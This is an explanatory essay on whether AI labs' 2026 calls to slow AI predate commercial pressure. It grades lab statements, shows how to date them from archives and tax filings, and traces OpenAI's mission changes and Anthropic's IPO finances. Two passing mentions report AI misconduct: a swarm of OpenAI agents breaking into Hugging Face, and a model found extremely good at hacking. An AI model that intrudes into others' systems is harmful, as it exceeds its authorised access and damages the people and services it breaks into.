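# Did AI labs call for a slowdown before commercial pressure grew? How to date and judge their statements

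## The claim and what counts as calling for a slowdown

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several of these labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and they asked governments and one another to slow it down or set limits on it. Some people then argued that the labs had begun urging caution late, when it suited them. Others replied that the same people had been saying this for more than ten years.

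The labs' founding dates matter because a warning that someone gave before having a company is hard to explain as an advertisement for that company. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Meta, then still called Facebook, opened its AI research lab in 2013. OpenAI started in December 2015. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023.

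The calls came in two bursts. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), a survey of the leaders' positions, records that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, called the direction correct. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join and said each lab should look after the safety of its own models. The second burst came on 30 November, when Amodei published an outline for legislation, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for humans to keep control of AI.

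Many observers saw all this as new. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) called it the labs' "new stance", and TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* described the executives as "suddenly" agreeing. Some also thought it served the labs' interests. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* (Huang and Isaac) reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told the labs to stop pretending that their motive was purely altruistic. The timing gave some grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. The best-documented reply is Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog post that collects early statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk and concludes that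 they gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies.

### Four claims in one

"The labs only recently endorsed safety measures or slowdowns" looks like a single claim that is either true or false. It holds at least four:

- the labs only recently warned that AI is dangerous;
- they only recently asked for rules;
- they only recently asked for a slowdown;
- they only recently delayed any work of their own.

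Each version of the claim needs its own evidence, and the answers can differ for the same person. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That sentence is enough to refute the first version in his case. In the same text he asked governments to regulate the development of such systems, which refutes the second. Neither statement is evidence for or against the third or fourth.

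Amodei's case is even clearer, because he has described the change himself. In the September essay, he wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI had been around since 2023 and that "it made little sense back then". He argued that the extra time would have been wasted because the models of that time were too weak to teach people much about controlling dangerous ones. So by his own account he came to support a slowdown only recently, but he had thought AI was dangerous for much longer. Astral Codex Ten reports that he was debating the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry.

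The fourth version requires evidence that a company delayed a training run or release for safety reasons. Unlike the other versions, it can't be settled by a quotation.

A claim about "the labs" also has to be checked separately for each of the five companies. Zuckerberg had not asked for a coordinated slowdown by mid-September 2026, so the third version is wrong about Meta in the opposite direction. "Recently" is too vague to check without a date.

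### Five grades of statement

Sorting statements by what they ask for takes care of most of this. Five grades are enough.

| Grade | What it contains | Question that separates it from the grade before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk warning | A statement that AI may be very dangerous, with no request attached | (none) |
| 2. Call for rules | A request for testing, licensing, disclosure or other regulation that need not slow anything | Does the speaker ask anyone to do something? |
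| 3. Conditional slowdown position | A statement that slowing would be right if a named condition holds | Does the speaker say that slowing itself would be right, or could a lab grant the whole request and carry on at full speed? |
| 4. Present call for a slowdown | A statement that development should slow now | Does the speaker think the reason for slowing already exists? |
| 5. Unilateral delay | A company holds back its own training or release without waiting for others | Which run or release did the company move, and by how long? |

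Warnings are usually easy to tell apart from calls for rules, but expressions of hope are harder to classify. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race between AI developers and said he hoped they could learn to cooperate. This stays at grade 1 because he didn't ask anyone to do anything specific, even though it fits well with what he asked for later.

The full-speed question is more useful at the next boundary between grades. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A lab could submit every model to such a body with almost no loss of speed, so the proposal is a call for rules. According to Business Standard, the body could also, in time, coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, and that part is grade 3. When a proposal fits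 two grades, its entry should list both.

The word "law" can also mislead, because a proposed law can be a request for a slowdown. In November Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Any lab that now does this without waiting would have to slow down to comply, so his request belongs at grade 4.

Reasonable people are most likely to disagree over whether a statement belongs in grade 3 or grade 4. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should be able to slow the most powerful AI for a while, but that this would work only with international coordination and some way to verify it, because a single lab that slowed down alone would just fall behind. (This summary comes from a Ukrainian technology site, GSMinfo, in *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, so the exact wording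 needs checking against the original.) That position is conditional, since slowing made sense only if there was coordination. Amodei's September essay also relies on coordination for two of its three steps, but by then he held that the current speed was already wrong and treated coordination as the means of reducing it.

To test this, we can ask whether the speaker would still say that AI is moving too fast if the rivals refused. If so, the statement is grade 4. Some readers will still want to mark the September essay down, because the only step Anthropic took on alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which does not by itself slow anything. That objection is fair, and writing the condition beside the grade would address it by letting readers see it.

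Grade 5 is an act, and a company can reach it without going through the other grades. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI did not need to ask anyone else to slow down first. Companies also endorse a slowdown without reaching grade 5. In mid-September, when four lab leaders were on record in favour of pacing, TechRadar pointed out that none of the companies behind the proposal had named a forthcoming model that would arrive later because of it.

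Companies also release models late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a disappointing result. A late release counts as a unilateral delay only if the company gave safety or security as the reason when it decided to delay.

### Pause, slowdown, rules

People in this dispute often use "pause" and "slowdown" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A pause stops a specified kind of training or release for a time. A slowdown lowers the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping training or release. The companies call a slowdown "pacing."

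A pause is the easier of the two to check because it applies to a specific activity and usually has a set length. The 2023 open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. If the labs had agreed, an outsider could at least have asked whether any such training was going on.

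A slowdown has no such marker. Altman said in September that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but nobody outside the company can observe how fast it otherwise could be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company in that position could slow down considerably and still improve its models faster than it did the year before. Amodei conceded this when he wrote that progress would still seem fast. TechRadar's complaint that pacing "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it" is about right.

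The practical proposals also differ in whether they would slow the building of stronger models. Business Standard lists what slowing could involve: delaying a large training run, holding back a release, limiting access to dangerous capabilities, tightening security, and requiring more outside evaluation. Delaying a training run would do so directly. Tighter security and more outside evaluation might, depending on how long the work takes and whether training waits for it. None of the proposals would take existing products away. As 80,000 Hours explains, people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do now while the labs built nothing stronger.

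### What to record beside the grade

A grade says what someone asked for. Four more facts decide how much the statement can prove about a company.

The first thing to check about a statement is who made it. In February 2015, Altman spoke as a private person and had no AI company to represent. In 2017, Amodei was an employee of OpenAI and could not commit it to anything. A chief executive can commit a company, and a formal company document does so more firmly, because outsiders can compare later editions with it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do, is such a document. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. That is evidence of employees' views, and neither company has adopted the position.

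A statement's audience also matters. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI, gave its executives an internal presentation on how to avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs working with an international body. What is known of the executives' reaction comes from Hedley's later memory of it. Because the talk was private, Hedley was not trying to impress the public. But it bound nobody, and outsiders could not hold OpenAI to it.

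The condition needs to be stated in full because some conditions are much easier to meet than others. In its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said that labs should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Whether that slows anyone depends on where the thresholds lie and who judges the safeguards. A condition such as "if every country signs a verified agreement" is far less likely to be met, and a speaker can call for a slowdown on those terms for years without having to act on it.

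The last difference is whose work would slow. In 2015 Altman wanted regulation that would, ideally, "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which is a request to slow other people. Amodei's September plan would slow every frontier company in the democracies together, and he said that this coordination would spare them a loss of commercial advantage. He also wanted to preserve the American lead over China. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model slowed Anthropic itself. These three slowdowns would require very different sacrifices from the speaker.

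### Two statements, graded

The first example is invented. The head of an AI company tells a parliamentary committee that anyone who trains a model above a certain size should first get a licence, and that the licensing office should see the results of the safety tests. A newspaper reports this under the headline "AI boss calls for pause on powerful models".

The executive asked for something, so the statement is more than a warning. But a lab could comply and carry on at full speed if the licensing office handled applications promptly, which makes it a call for rules, grade 2. The headline puts the statement two grades too high. The office might be slow, and licensing would then delay things, but the grade depends on what the speaker requested, not on side effects. Two years later, the same executive says that a pause would be a mistake, and reporters who look up the old story wrongly conclude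 that the executive has changed position.

If the executive had also testified that the office should grant no licences until someone has a working safety test, the testimony would have been a request to stop training now, and the newspaper would have been right. A grader needs the full text because one sentence like this can change the result.

The second example is real. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In the next sentence he wrote that at this stage "we" need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

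He can consistently reject a pause and ask for a slowdown, given what the two words mean. He asks for the slowdown now, which is grade 4. In the first sentence, he also says in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That is a grade 3 position on stopping, conditional on a change in the company's own belief. Elsewhere in the essay, he asks for mandatory testing (grade 2) and announces that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (grade 5).

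An editor can make an accurate headline from either half, such as "Anthropic chief rejects AI pause" or "Anthropic chief says AI must slow down". A reader who saw only one would come away with a firm but incomplete idea of what he thinks.

The actual headlines varied even more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) combined grades 5 and 2 in its headline. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) repeated a report that Amodei "Calls For Laws To Slow the Frontier", which is grade 4. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), following Bloomberg, said he urged "US power to pause AI". This is accurate, but a hurried reader may miss the word "power". He wanted the government to be able to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards, and did not ask it to use that power on the whole industry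 at once. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen covered the statements from all the labs under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", a request Amodei had declined to make. Only the longer reports, such as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, included both of his sentences side by side.

### How both camps cite true facts

Someone who thinks the labs' position is new can cite Amodei's own remark about 2023, the letter that he and Altman did not sign, and the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic kept building stronger models in the years that followed. Someone who thinks it is old can cite statements by Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2013, and Musk's 2014 remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". All of this evidence is accurate, but the first set concerns slowing down (grades 3 to 5) and the second concerns danger and regulation (grades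 1 and 2), so each side can accept the other's evidence without changing its mind.

Critics who show that the request for a slowdown is new often treat the fear behind it as new too, which the early record rules out. Defenders tend to assume that because the fear is old, the request must be too, but at least in Amodei's case, that is false by his own account. Astral Codex Ten carefully claims only that the *warnings* are the same. But the post opens with the recent suggestions that the labs coordinate to slow AI, so a reader could easily conclude that Amodei had been suggesting this since 2013.

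A request can be new and still sincere. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, both from 2026: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether or not those reasons are good, someone who held them could move from grade 1 to grade 4 in one summer and have been honest both before and after.

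Sacks's challenge shows the same shift in meaning more clearly. He told the labs that if they did not want to build superintelligence, the easiest course was to agree not to build it, and that making restraint conditional on their preferred regulations would look like blackmail. The labs' current call for a slowdown came with requests for rules, but he was asking for something closer to a unilateral delay. Quoting Altman's 2015 warnings, or any number of other early warnings, does not answer him. Evidence that a lab held back a training run on a known date would at least be the right kind of answer.

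## How to date a statement and track later changes to it

A single statement can have four dates: the day someone said it, the day it became public, the day the press picked it up, and the day the speaker changed it. These can be months or years apart, so whether a lab spoke early or late can depend on which date we use. We also need to know when a position ended, because a company that took a position in 2018 and gave it up in 2020 can't claim in 2026 to have held it all along.

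### The procedure

1. Find the earliest full text. A news report usually quotes a sentence or two, often from a later repetition. Follow the quotation back to the complete document, then search for the same wording in older documents by the same speaker.

2. Write down four dates separately: said, published, widely reported, revised. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, gives an example of how far apart they can be. Under an agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In 2023 the two companies privately agreed to define AGI by a level of profit, about $100 billion. The public learned of this in December 2024, when The Information reported it.

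3. Confirm the date with a contemporaneous source, a record that somebody made at the time. A news story from the same week will do, and so will a copy that an outsider saved.

4. Compare archived versions. Web archives keep dated copies of pages, called captures. Open the oldest and the newest. If a sentence appears in only one of them, open a capture about halfway between and keep halving the gap until two neighbouring captures differ. The edit happened between those two dates. Ten or so steps are enough for a thousand captures, although the method assumes a single change and can miss a sentence that someone deleted and later restored.

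5. Record how the position ended, if it did. Look for an explicit withdrawal, or for a later text that can't stand alongside the earlier one. Willison dated the end of the Microsoft clause in the second way. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and he concluded, with a hedge, that the clause was dead. A later text that merely leaves the position out does not settle the matter.

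### Which sources to trust for a date

The best source for dating a public position is usually a dated page that the speaker published, because it supplies both the full text and the date. But the publisher can change the text later and leave the old date at the top. Companies sometimes number their editions, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a quotation then needs its edition number. Other pages have only a month or no date. The OpenAI Charter, a short statement of the company's principles, has no date. Willison dates it to April 2018, which is precise enough to place it before a cut-off in 2019 but not to show whether it came before or after another event that month. The Charter's opening refers to a strategy refined "over the past two years", which fits 2018, but someone who opens the page in 2026 could easily think those two years began in 2024.

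A web archive's capture of a page is very good evidence of what the page said on a given day, because the company can't edit an outsider's copy. It is weaker evidence of when the words first appeared, because the capture date is only the latest possible publication date. Willison found the present wording of the Charter in a capture from 11 March 2019, but anyone who took that for the publication date would be eleven months late. This mistake always makes a statement look newer than it is, which favours the critics in this dispute.

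Tax filings have fixed wording and a legal purpose, but they date a statement only roughly. American charities describe their mission on a form they file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public may not see the form until most of another year has passed.

Court exhibits often include emails with exact timestamps. People tend to write more frankly in private, so these emails are better evidence of what someone believed than of any public position. However, litigants choose which messages to submit, usually years later. The emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the main example here.

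Recollection is the least reliable kind of evidence, whether it comes from a memoir, an interview or court testimony. OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) gives two dates for the company's start, the announcement in December 2015 and the beginning of work a few weeks later. Hindsight can also affect what people remember. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". That is good evidence of what he thought in 2026, but anyone who wants to know how OpenAI explained its caution at the time has to find what it published then.

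Even sworn testimony can leave events undated. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted that it lacked detail about when and why. The transcript has an exact date, but until someone finds out which models he meant, it can't be used to place the delays before or after other events.

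### When "safely" left OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's tax filings show how its mission statement changed over time. For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) copied the mission text from each filing for 2016 through 2024, using a public database run by the news organisation ProPublica. He then had an AI coding tool load the texts into git, the system programmers use to record changes to files, and give each version a date to match its year. The resulting page shows which words OpenAI added or deleted from one filing to the next. It looks like a log kept at the time, but Willison says he faked the dates.

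| Year the filing covers | Mission text |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | No more mention of sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | "As a whole" gone |
| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI itself will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
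| 2022 | "Safely" added before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The filings for 2017, 2019 and 2023 repeat the text of the year before.

"Safely" was therefore in the mission statement in only two filings, the ones for 2022 and 2023. The filing without it covers 2024 and became public in November 2025. The press noticed the change in February 2026, after an article by Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability. A reader who relied on the headlines would date the change more than a year after the end of 2024.

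OpenAI probably chose the form's new wording between January and November 2025, since nobody can complete a form about 2024 until the year is over. In December 2024, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* set out OpenAI's plan to restructure, and the company completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Fortune reported in its headline that OpenAI removed "safely" when it restructured. That timing is consistent with the likely dates, but the filing alone can't show that the restructuring caused the change in wording.

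Other details in the Fortune article contradict its own list of the filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but on the list it appears only in 2022 and 2023. The phrase "safe AI technology" had been there from the start, which may explain the mistake. She also counted six changes, but there were six versions and therefore only five changes. These mistakes are small, and the article is still useful. Anyone can correct them in a few minutes by reading the filings.

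More importantly, the words of the "new" mission statement had been on OpenAI's website since 2018. The same sentence is in the Charter, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general that May. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying "We rephrased our mission", and presents this as its explanation of the latest change. But for about six years OpenAI had one mission statement on its website and another on its tax forms, and then it put the website's version on the form. OpenAI did remove "safely" from the form, but this is weak evidence that its view of safety changed in 2024 or 2025.

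People also date the sentence too early. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said that the company was founded in 2015, gave the AGI sentence as its mission, and said that it remained dedicated to "that same mission". The mission is worded differently in the 2016 filing. He may well be right that the purpose stayed the same, but it would be a mistake to quote the 2018 sentence as something OpenAI wrote in 2015.

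The edit that removed "safely" also removed a phrase that matters more to the question of commercial pressure. Every filing from 2016 to 2023 had described OpenAI's work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The removal of that phrase got much less attention.

Willison notes that the IRS can use the mission text on the tax form to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption. But the mission that OpenAI's directors have to serve is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it. A full history would trace changes to that document separately.

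### Did OpenAI drop its promise to stop competing?

The Charter contains the closest thing to an early slowdown commitment in OpenAI's published record. OpenAI worries there that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

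This is a conditional slowdown position (grade 3), and a demanding one, since the company making the promise would itself have to give way. Keeping the promise would remove one competitor from the race and some of the incentive to cut corners. It would not necessarily slow AI as a whole, because the leading project would gain OpenAI's help.

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post does not include the promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treated the post as a new version of the 2018 document and headed one section "OpenAI will no longer step aside". She is right that the promise is missing, but its absence alone does not show that OpenAI decided to abandon it.

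OpenAI's website does not support that. A copy of the Charter from 8 April 2026, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, contains the promise. A copy of OpenAI's own page from 24 June, two months after Altman's post, contains it in identical wording. Not For Private Gain found it still there in September. Altman neither repeals nor mentions the Charter in his post. He promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so if he had meant to withdraw the commitment, he was obliged to say so.

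OpenAI now draws on both texts. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 describes its work as "guided by five core principles" (OpenAI, 2026), which are Altman's. That same month, OpenAI's *About* page still carried the Charter's line that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI has not explained whether the Charter or the new principles would prevail if they conflicted.

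The October 2025 restructuring is another reason not to call the Charter obsolete. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must consider the public's interests as well as its shareholders'. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, attached conditions. In a memorandum signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) on 27 October, OpenAI agreed that the new company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company is to use those principles in carrying out its mission.

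A researcher who read only the company's own account could miss this, because the Charter appears in neither Taylor's announcement nor OpenAI's *Our structure*. The word "charter" can also mislead, because "PBC Delaware charter" in the California memorandum means the new company's certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter.

That difference affects how much the promise is worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include the former OpenAI adviser Page Hedley, welcomed the Charter's survival as an important concession. It also pointed out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The California memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but not before an edit to the Charter. OpenAI would presumably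 break the agreement if it took the Charter down, but it is less clear whether it could quietly reword one paragraph.

The Charter had a stronger position before the October 2025 restructuring. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Since the restructuring, directors have had to put the mission ahead of profit only in decisions about safety and security. So if the promise did become weaker, the legal documents point to October 2025 rather than April 2026 as the date.

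A fair entry for the promise would record that OpenAI published it in April 2018, accepted the Charter again as a condition of restructuring in October 2025, left the promise out of its new principles in April 2026, and still had it on its website that September. It should add that OpenAI has said little about how it now regards the commitment. Not For Private Gain asked in November 2025 how OpenAI would put the promise into practice, and asked again ten months later. Critics can reasonably doubt that OpenAI would keep the promise, but they can't cite a date on which OpenAI withdrew it.

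### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to date a position by its latest repetition. Someone who first saw the promise to stop competing when reading the California memorandum might date it to October 2025, seven and a half years late, and conclude that OpenAI invented it to win over regulators. The same thing happens when a reporter asks an executive an old question and prints the answer as news. Searching older texts for the speaker's exact phrases catches most of these cases, but speakers also rephrase themselves, so it helps to search for the idea too.

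People also mistake silence for opposition. The entry for Altman and Amodei beside the 2023 pause letter should be "did not sign", because "opposed" would require a statement from them at the time. Amodei's account of his 2023 view, written in September 2026, is a recollection and a good reason to look for what he said in 2023. Silence doesn't prove continued agreement either, since a company can leave a promise on its website for years because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it.

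The last common error is to quote a sentence without its condition. Desmarais described OpenAI as having been committed to stopping its own models to assist "any project" that was value-aligned and safety-conscious and came closer to AGI. The Charter's promise is to stop competing, and it applies only when the other project is close to succeeding. Altman's new principles can be misread in a similar way. He predicts that OpenAI may sometimes need to wait while it works with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Quoted without the sentence's opening, "We expect there will be periods", those words sound like a promise to halt. Altman doesn't specify what would trigger a wait or who would decide when the problems are solved.

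## When commercial pressure on the labs began to grow

Anyone who says the labs urged caution "before commercial pressure grew" has to say when it grew, and there is no agreed date. Altman asked for regulation in a March 2015 blog post, four years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm but a year after Google bought DeepMind. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, almost four years after ChatGPT's release but nearly ten weeks before Anthropic's shares started trading, so even that call counts as early if the cut-off is the stock-market listing.

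### Four kinds of pressure

"Commercial pressure" covers at least four things, which started at different times in different companies.

Comparing a lab's cash with the payments it has promised shows whether it needs more capital. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, found that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and liquid investments in June 2026, and contracts for computing power and infrastructure that could cost up to $807 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives a figure of about $895 billion for the commitments, from a later version of the company's filing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic could pay the first year's bills out of savings, but it needs years of growth or new investors to pay the rest.

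Prices and release dates can reveal rivalry between labs, which can begin before they have any revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut prices for its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. The labs also compete for investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI hurried to secure funding commitments before Anthropic's listing.

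A lab depends more on revenue when customers supply more of its money and can leave more easily. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Google and Meta can support their labs with advertising income, so a bad year for their AI products would hurt them less.

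Duties to public shareholders begin when a company lists its shares. Google and Meta were already listed when they acquired or opened their labs, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if we exclude labs owned by larger listed companies.

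Anthropic's public shareholders have little formal power. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice". Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and hurt employees who own stock. The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and they have to hold most of those shares for up to a year.

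### The candidate dates

In **January 2014**, Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. DeepMind no longer had to look for investors, but it now belonged to a company with shareholders and products, so this is the natural early date for the growth of commercial pressure on DeepMind. The date is of little use for OpenAI or Anthropic, which did not exist yet, except that OpenAI's founders would soon worry about Google's lead.

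In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. From then on, OpenAI had backers who expected a return. Yet for years afterwards, OpenAI kept the line in its tax filings about needing no financial return, so a company's description of itself is a poor guide to when the pressure started.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on **30 November 2022**. This is the best single date for the whole industry, because ChatGPT's success affected every lab at about the same time. Anthropic launched its own chatbot, Claude, a few months later. The November date marks a jump in rivalry, which came before the large revenues.

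In January 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google followed in October with up to $2 billion. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, published that July, described Anthropic's belief that leading on safety required building advanced models itself. That strategy made the company's safety work depend on raising a great deal of money. The exact day can matter here. Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, before it announced Amazon's investment on 25 September, but the two companies must have been negotiating while Anthropic finished the policy.

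Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold 956 million of them and its founders sold the other 23 million or so, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which brought the total to more than $107 billion. The Paypers reports that Reuters called the listing the largest stock-market debut on record.

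A company starts to care what public investors think well before its shares begin trading. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) shows that by 3 December 2025 the press was reporting that Anthropic had brought in a law firm to prepare. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing. 1 June is a better cut-off than 19 November because the company made the announcement that day, and it puts Amodei's September essay after the pressure began rather than before. A stricter critic could use December 2025, but that date rests on press reports.

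### How fast revenue grew

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's year-end figures for 2023 to 2025. Amodei has given round numbers for Anthropic's first two years of sales. The figure for July 2025 is from Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based partly on interviews with him. The last column shows Anthropic's booked revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and The Tech Portal took from the company's filings.

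| Year | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Anthropic booked revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion (company) | about $100 million (company) | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6 billion (company) | about $1 billion (company) | $386 million |
| 2025 | over $20 billion (company) | nearly $4.5 billion in July (press profile) | $4.59 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion or nearly $70 billion (unnamed sources) | $67.8 billion (four times third-quarter revenue) | $33.24 billion in nine months |

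OpenAI's latest figure is uncertain. Axios reported nearly $70 billion on 29 September. In October a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by year-end. One report may have mixed up the current rate and the forecast.

When a company grows as fast as Anthropic, its run rate can be very different from its booked revenue. Anthropic's run rate was nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, but it had booked only $1.16 billion in the first half of that year. Critics and defenders can therefore both cite accurate figures while disagreeing about how much money was at stake.

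The table also separates dependence on revenue from the other pressures. In 2023 Anthropic had large investors but hardly any sales to protect. It came to depend heavily on customers only in 2025, later than every date above except the listing.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is the prospectus, which is written for people deciding whether to buy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, and covers the same subject.

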